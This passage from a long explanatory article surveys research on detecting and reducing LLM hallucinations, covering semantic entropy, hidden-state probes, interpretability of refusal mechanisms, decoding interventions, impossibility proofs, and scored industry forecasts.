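The test counted every wrong answer, including errors that a model makes consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect. Semantic entropy's lead therefore suggests that arbitrary errors made up a large part of these models' mistakes. P(True) appeared to improve as models got larger, so semantic entropy's lead over it might be smaller for the most capable models.

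For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Averaging the entropy across a claim's questions identified false claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Grouping can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not entail the exact date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

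### Later results and a cheaper variant

Semantic entropy did less well in a test on long answers from newer models. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to detect invented names, dates and citations. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was about 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 for a score based on the probabilities of the tokens the model had chosen. Even on trivia questions, the uncertainty of the next token predicted that model's errors slightly better than semantic entropy did (0.94 against 0.91), and it requires only one answer.

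Another drawback is the extra computation, since the standard version needs ten answers and comparisons between them. In 2024 Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes, small classifiers that estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity without generating the extra answers. According to Obeso and colleagues, the probes are competitive with the full method but less accurate.

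*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that hospitals use semantic entropy as a "safety gate", one of several layers of protection. The other layers matter because semantic entropy would miss a medical misconception that the model repeats every time.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is true. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the numbers.

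Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained and tested probes on 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For example, they paired "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with a version that gave 34. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising the facts.

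Average accuracy with the best layer was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, with a few examples, gave about 54%. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the training text contained more about cities.

The probes did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. The probe on the best layer classified 64% correctly, or 71% after the researchers used some of the sentences to adjust the threshold for calling a sentence true. GPT-4 classified 84% correctly from the text alone. Asking a stronger model could therefore work better than a probe for checking a small model's sentences.

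Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model internally represents whether a statement is true. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that they trained their probe only on affirmative sentences, and describes a critique which found that the probe had learned something that correlated with truth in those sentences but not in others. *Truth is Universal* still argues that models represent truth internally. Azaria and Mitchell's labels also recorded only whether a statement was true, so the probe's success is not evidence about lying, despite their paper's title.

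### Catching invented names as the model writes

Obeso's team wanted to detect errors before the model had finished an answer. They collected long answers to thousands of questions on many subjects, and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label each name, date or citation as supported or not. Their simplest probe computes a score for every token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's hidden state near the end of the network. The probe learns the list of weights w and the number b, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the date.

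A second version, the LoRA probe, also adds a small number of trainable parameters to the model. These can change what the model writes, but penalizing such changes kept its output almost the same with little loss of accuracy. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many subjects | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
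| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Competition maths | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' training data included no medical or maths questions of these kinds. The maths result is more surprising because the answers contained no invented names for the probes to detect.

The team used the same automatic labels to train the probes and to test them on the long answers, and these labels contain errors. When the team put 904 known errors into Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Probes are also meant to detect items that are false in themselves, so they may miss a sentence that falsely links two real people.

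The best probes found about 70% of the invented items in long answers when set to a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of the correct ones. Their usefulness depends on how common errors are. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses two sets of test data: about 59% of the tokens in the set from a small model called TinyLlama are hallucinated, but only 6% of those in a set from the larger Mistral-7B. If a detector had the probes' error rates for tokens, about 9% of its warnings would be false on the first set and about 70% on the second.

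Obeso and colleagues also had the software stop an answer and write "I don't know" when a token's score was too high. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping doubtful answers raised its accuracy on the rest, but meaningfully reducing false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

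### Familiar names and the default refusal

A probe can predict an error without revealing its cause. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for part of the cause with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active "features" from a large collection. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. The team found some that respond when the model recognises a film or an athlete, and others that respond when it doesn't.

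They then changed the strength of these features while a chat model was running, and this changed whether it refused to answer. They had found the features in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that chat training used an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. The features also affected later parts of the network that normally bring together facts about a person or thing.

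*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) described a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation containing 30 million features, and traced which features influenced one another. By default, the model activates features that lead it to say it can't answer. When it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, features for known subjects suppress this refusal and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the refusal isn't suppressed and the model declines to answer.

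The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. In an example from a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a well-known one that he didn't write. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

The approximation can be wrong, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. In a simpler case, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but answered "Sacramento" when they replaced its Texas features with California features. They tested the refusal mechanism the same way. Anthropic reports in its short account of the study that switching on the known-answer features, or suppressing the refusal, made the model claim quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

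These interventions are good evidence that the mechanism affects what this model says, but they don't show how many hallucinations it causes. Lindsey and colleagues found their method informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases. The explanation does fit HalluHard's finding that models often declined questions about invented things but guessed about real but obscure ones.

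A model can also recognise a subject without having the right facts about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Ferrando's work to Arabic. The small Google model it tested confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and changing the entity features still affected this false answer.

### Correcting the answer while writing it

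Other methods use internal activity to change the output. DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the next-token probabilities at the end of the network with those computed from an earlier layer:

score = ln P_final(token) − ln P_early(token)

Suppose the final layer gives 1890 a probability of 0.6 and 1882 a probability of 0.3, while the earlier layer gives both 0.3. The scores are 0.69 for 1890 and 0 for 1882, so the method favours 1890 more strongly than the model did. The method is based on the idea that later layers contribute more factual knowledge. DoLa considers only tokens that the final layer already finds plausible, because otherwise an unlikely token could get the highest score if the earlier layer gave it an even lower probability. DoLa raised the TruthfulQA scores of Llama models by 12 to 17 percentage points.

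Inference-time intervention, from Kenneth Li and colleagues in the same year, uses probes to find directions in a model's hidden states that separate true answers from false ones. It then shifts the model's activity in the "true" direction at every token. This raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The team found the directions using other TruthfulQA questions, so the gain may be smaller on other tests. A stronger shift made the answers less helpful.

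Chain-of-Verification, from Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta, requires only more prompts. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would check its facts, answers them separately and then revises the draft. In the better versions, it can't see the draft while answering, so it is less likely to copy its errors. For biographies by a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the FActScore rose from 56% to 71%. Because the method uses no outside source, a false claim can still survive if the model gives the same false answer to the checking question.

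### How well detectors transfer

A detector is most useful if it works on subjects and models that its developers never tested. Farquhar's team found that their trained classifier performed worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training examples.

Obeso's probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when it checked another model's text, though running that text through the probe's own model takes extra computation. Probes on larger models did better, and all probes did worse on text written by larger models. The length of the training answers mattered more. On long text, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. On short text, probes trained on long answers scored less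 than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

Other papers from 2025 reported worse results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that detectors were close to random outside their training data, even when the new task was also question answering. More elaborate methods had no clear advantage over simple probes. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* cited several earlier papers that reported poor transfer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* applied probes to altered versions of familiar statements and argued that the signal for truth depends on superficial resemblance.

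*HACK* (2025), by contrast, reports a loss of less than 5% when its probes were tested in new settings, but only the prompt style changed. Obeso's comparison between models also kept the question types and labelling method the same. These results suggest that probes work better on a new model or prompt than on a new task. More varied training may help. In the 2022 Anthropic study, it raised the result for the maths problems, a task in neither training set, from 0.62 to 0.75.

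Very high scores should be interpreted with caution. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for probes on the question-answering part of HaluEval, where methods based on repeated answers did no better than chance. But the probes may have relied on length, which is enough to distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones in part of HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored 0.90 to 0.93.

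These figures are also somewhat optimistic because they come from whichever layer did best in each model. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of detection results that come from how a benchmark was built, avoided this by fixing its layers before any results were available, at the same relative depths in all twelve models.

The most recent work uses one model to check text from others, including commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an observer model reads the text, and a probe on the observer's hidden states predicts whether a supplied document supports the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 on the combined data but 0.859 when the researchers scored each task separately and took the average. Error rates differ between tasks, so a detector scores somewhat higher on the combined data just by recognising the task. The researchers did not test whether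 a probe built for one observer works with another, but they expect it wouldn't, so a new observer would need a new probe. Extracting the hidden states takes less than an hour on one specialised chip.

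## Whether hallucination can be eliminated

None of the methods described so far removes false statements completely. Whether hallucination can be eliminated depends partly on the goal, and people who disagree about it often have different goals in mind. The goal may be a model that answers every question correctly, one that declines every question it would get wrong, or one that makes errors too rarely to bother anyone.

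### Better models and more reasoning

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued in November 2024 that more computation would help with hallucination. He said it could be used in pretraining, later training, and "thinking", in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, he said that people still had to judge whether an answer was hallucinated, and that answers they could largely trust were several years away.

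The best evidence for this view comes from errors that follow a rule. A reasoning model could count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" when an ordinary model from the same company could not. Newer models also answer more factual questions correctly. GPT-5 got 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right in 2025, and GPT-5.5 got 57% right in April 2026, according to the website Live in the Future. When GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer nearly nine times out of ten, more often than GPT-5 had. It still gave fewer false answers in total, under 39 per 100 questions compared with about 49 for GPT-5, because it answered more questions correctly.

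Greater knowledge therefore reduces errors even if the model never learns when not to answer, but it can't remove them all. In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, regardless of a model's size or how well it searches and reasons, because some questions are ambiguous or have no available answer. A model that answers every question will get some of those wrong.

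### Declining the remaining questions

The same blog post states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

Other writers have reported the opposite. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* says OpenAI believes language models will always hallucinate, and IIT Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* calls hallucinations inevitable and cites the 2025 preprint. The confusion probably comes from the statistical lower bound, which applies only to pretrained models.

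Current chatbots don't abstain well enough. In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models from late 2025 how each SimpleQA answer would be scored. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the added consistency check, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right. Because the models were told the penalty, unstated scoring rules can't be the only reason they guess.

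Users may also resist models that admit ignorance. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria that many people preferred confident falsehoods to such admissions.

### A limit of this kind of model

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a mathematical argument against current language models in a debate in March 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

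P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time could not become reliably factual without a major redesign. He favours systems that learn how the world works and plan their output before producing it.

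The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. If a model corrected nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate would be 0.01%, and answers of 1,000 tokens would be correct 90% of the time. Reasoning models do sometimes correct themselves. Kalai and Vempala also found that writing one word at a time is not in itself a statistical cause of hallucination. But LeCun's concern has some support in practice. HalluHard found that errors in law, research and medicine became more frequent as conversations went on.

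Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, attributes hallucination to how models store knowledge. He often cites a chatbot's false claim that he has a pet chicken called Henrietta. He argues that a language model keeps no separate record for each person but learns which pieces of information tend to occur together, so it can attach a detail from one person's life to somebody else. He recommends combining neural networks with explicit databases and rules of inference.

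This explains many invented biographical details well. It is less convincing as a claim that models cannot tell what they know, because researchers have found features inside them that respond to familiar names and help suppress a refusal. This mechanism sometimes fails, but developers may be able to improve it. Marcus's remedy also overlaps with current practice, since chatbots already use search engines and run calculations in code. If such systems make fewer errors, he can reasonably credit the added tools.

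### Invention as the useful part

Karpathy, then at OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do". In the post, which Willison (2023) republished, he called the models "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts the dream, which is shaped by the model's hazy recollection of its training documents, and people call the result a hallucination only if it is false. The Decoder notes that he still considered hallucination a problem in assistants and saw ways to make them more reliable, so his argument is about the underlying model and doesn't excuse false answers from a chatbot.

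Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing at Microsoft, equated hallucination with creativity in a February 2023 remark that Willison (2023) quotes. He said that clamping down on it was "super-boring" because the chatbot would answer "I don't know" all the time or only read out search results, which could themselves be wrong. He thought a less confident tone would be a better correction.

Some scientists use "hallucination" for a method of discovery. In 2021 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington started with random protein sequences and changed them step by step until a neural network predicted that they would fold into a well-defined shape. The team called this hallucination, in the same favourable sense as Mjolsness. They produced 129 of the proteins in bacteria, and 27 showed signs of folding as predicted. Detailed structures of three of them closely matched the designs.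 The network was not a language model, and the laboratory tests matter more to the comparison than the shared name. The team treated the designs as proposals to test, and most of the 129 failed, whereas a chatbot usually presents an invented citation as real.

Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A program that only repeats error-free training text makes no mistakes, but it produces nothing new.

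*Innovation* links hallucination to statements absent from the training corpus, but this link follows partly from its definition of hallucination. In its framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a true discovery would count as a hallucination. An assistant needs a narrower restraint. It can invent a plot for a novel and still decline to invent a date for a biography.

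### A proof that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, offer the best-known proof that nobody can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a program that accepts any text and always returns an output. A "ground truth" function gives the one correct output for every input. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

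The proof uses Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century diagonal argument:

1. Put the models in a numbered list, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry.
2. Put all possible questions in a numbered list.
3. Look up how model 0 answers question 0, and define the truth about question 0 as something else. Do the same for model 1 and question 1, and so on.
4. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

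The answers in this example are invented, and the ones in bold determine the truth:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes | yes |

A single error per model might not matter, so Xu and colleagues extend the argument. For each question, they define the correct answer as one that no model up to and including that question's number gives. Such an answer always exists because an answer can be any string of text. Model 0 is then wrong about every question, and model 50 is wrong about every question from number 50 onwards.

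For a program to be able to compute f, another program must be able to generate the list of models. Xu and colleagues say this is possible for all current language models because their running time is bounded. It is impossible for the set of all programs that always return an answer, so for that general case they define a separate f for each model.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthened this result in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, showing that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. The complete list of models exists mathematically, but no program can generate it, so no program of any kind could answer correctly according to that truth.

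### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a model that is right in every conceivable world. It doesn't show that any model must be wrong about the questions people ask in the real world, because the proof defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers. Xu and colleagues argue that the result still applies because their formal world is part of the real world. They also name real problems that models with limited running time can't solve, such as listing every string of n characters that uses only two letters. For n = 20 the list has 1,048,576 entries, and each additional character doubles it. An incomplete list counts as a hallucination under their definition, but few people would call it a fabricated fact.

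Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Recalling the opening date of a bridge or the name of a court case is such a problem. They also say their general theorem does not apply to a model that gets outside knowledge from a search engine or database, as many chatbots now do.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" treats abstention inconsistently. Under its formal definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground-truth function f gives another answer. But the paper accepts in its discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claims only that a model that answers some unfamiliar questions "will hallucinate in some formal world". This claim is weak, because even a model that correctly dates the opening of the Forth Bridge to 1890 hallucinates in a formal world where the bridge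 opened in 1891.

Kalai and colleagues list Xu's paper among those they disagree with. Their counterexample, the program with a database and a calculator, never makes a false statement, but under Xu's formal definition it hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know", which is most of the time. Neither result refutes the other, because the two teams disagree about whether abstention is an error.

Imamura examined what remains impossible if abstention is allowed. In this setting, a program must reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to every mathematical statement it receives. No such program can say "yes" to every statement that a standard system of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement it can disprove. If the system can neither prove nor disprove a statement, a search through all possible proofs would never end. The program must therefore stop searching at some point, and it has no general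 way to tell whether a longer search would find a proof. If it never answers wrongly, it must abstain on some statements that the system can prove or disprove.

The limit is real, but it does not apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where a program can in principle determine whether any statement is true or false. Imamura also says that his theorem gives no estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate.

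### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but argue that the number of such inputs matters less than how often they come up. Suppose people ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 20 onwards wrong errs on infinitely many questions, yet the probability that a user asks one of them is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

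They then prove that a training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. The method memorises question-and-answer pairs up to a certain length and returns empty text for everything else. With enough data, the training set will include nearly all the short questions, and longer ones will be rare.

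Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ training examples for questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space. "When did the Forth Bridge open?" is too long to fit that limit. The proof also assumes that every training answer is acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. Suzuki and colleagues use the memoriser to show that the diagonal argument sets no minimum error rate, and don't propose it as a practical system. They conclude that hallucinations in practice must come from the data or the algorithm.

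This does not contradict the statistical lower bound for pretrained models, because hardly any common fact would appear only once in a dataset as large as the memoriser needs. Developers have far less data than that, so the lower bound is a better guide to pretraining today.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that users will always ask about things the training data did not cover, because new people, events and tasks keep appearing. This is a good reason to doubt that training alone will eliminate errors. It is a weaker argument that false statements are inevitable, because a model could still look up the new information or reply that it doesn't have it.

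### Forecasts and later measurements

Executives have made more specific predictions than theorists but rarely name a test for them. The table includes one forecast from a critic, LeCun, and one claim from OpenAI's researchers.

| Speaker and date | Claim | What measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, March 2023 | Within five years, nobody in their right mind would use models that write one token at a time | Not due until 2028. Such models were still in wide use in 2026. |
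| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | Developers would largely eliminate hallucinations by 2025 | Wrong for questions answered from memory. In November 2025 only three of 36 models on AA-Omniscience gave more right answers than wrong ones. With search, GPT-5 Thinking got about 95% of SimpleQA right. |
| Sam Altman, June 2023 | The problem would be in a "much, much better place" in one and a half to two years, and people would no longer talk about it | The first part is too vague to score. The second was wrong: in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 drew headlines for hallucinating more than o1. |
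| Jensen Huang, November 2024 | Answers people can largely trust were several years away | Too vague to score, with no date or test. |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Models probably hallucinated less than people, depending on the measure, but in more surprising ways | Too vague to score, because he named no measure. Four AI products beat lawyers in a legal research test that October, but that covers one field. |
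| Kalai and colleagues, September 2025 | Accuracy will never reach 100%, but hallucinations are not inevitable | No deadline. When errors were expensive, four frontier models did worse than a program that always abstains. |
| Jensen Huang, February 2026 | AI was "no longer hallucinating" | False as stated. In HalluHard, from early 2026, the best average rate with web search was 30%. |

Most of these speakers had a commercial interest. Suleyman ran the chatbot company Inflection AI when he made his forecast, Altman and Amodei head OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of Kalai's team worked at OpenAI. LeCun had less to gain in 2023, but he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops an alternative to language models. These interests are a reason to ask for measurements, though they don't make the claims wrong.

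Suleyman didn't define "largely eliminated," which makes his forecast harder to score with confidence. He was close to right for short questions answered with search, but far off for obscure professional knowledge or detailed citations. A clearly testable forecast would specify the test, the date, the share of questions the model must attempt and the highest acceptable share of false answers. Without a required share of attempts, a model could pass by declining every question.

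Huang's two statements are hard to reconcile, because he made the second only about fifteen months after saying that a solution would take several years. Nvidia sells the chips that he said the solution would require. He made the second statement in a CNBC interview, after Meta, Amazon and Google, three of Nvidia's largest customers, had announced more spending on AI infrastructure and their share prices had fallen. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* acknowledges that he may have meant errors had become rare. It rightly calls his literal claim false, but it also treats hallucination as an unavoidable product of the models' probability-based architecture. None of the proofs shows that hallucination is unavoidable for a model that can abstain.
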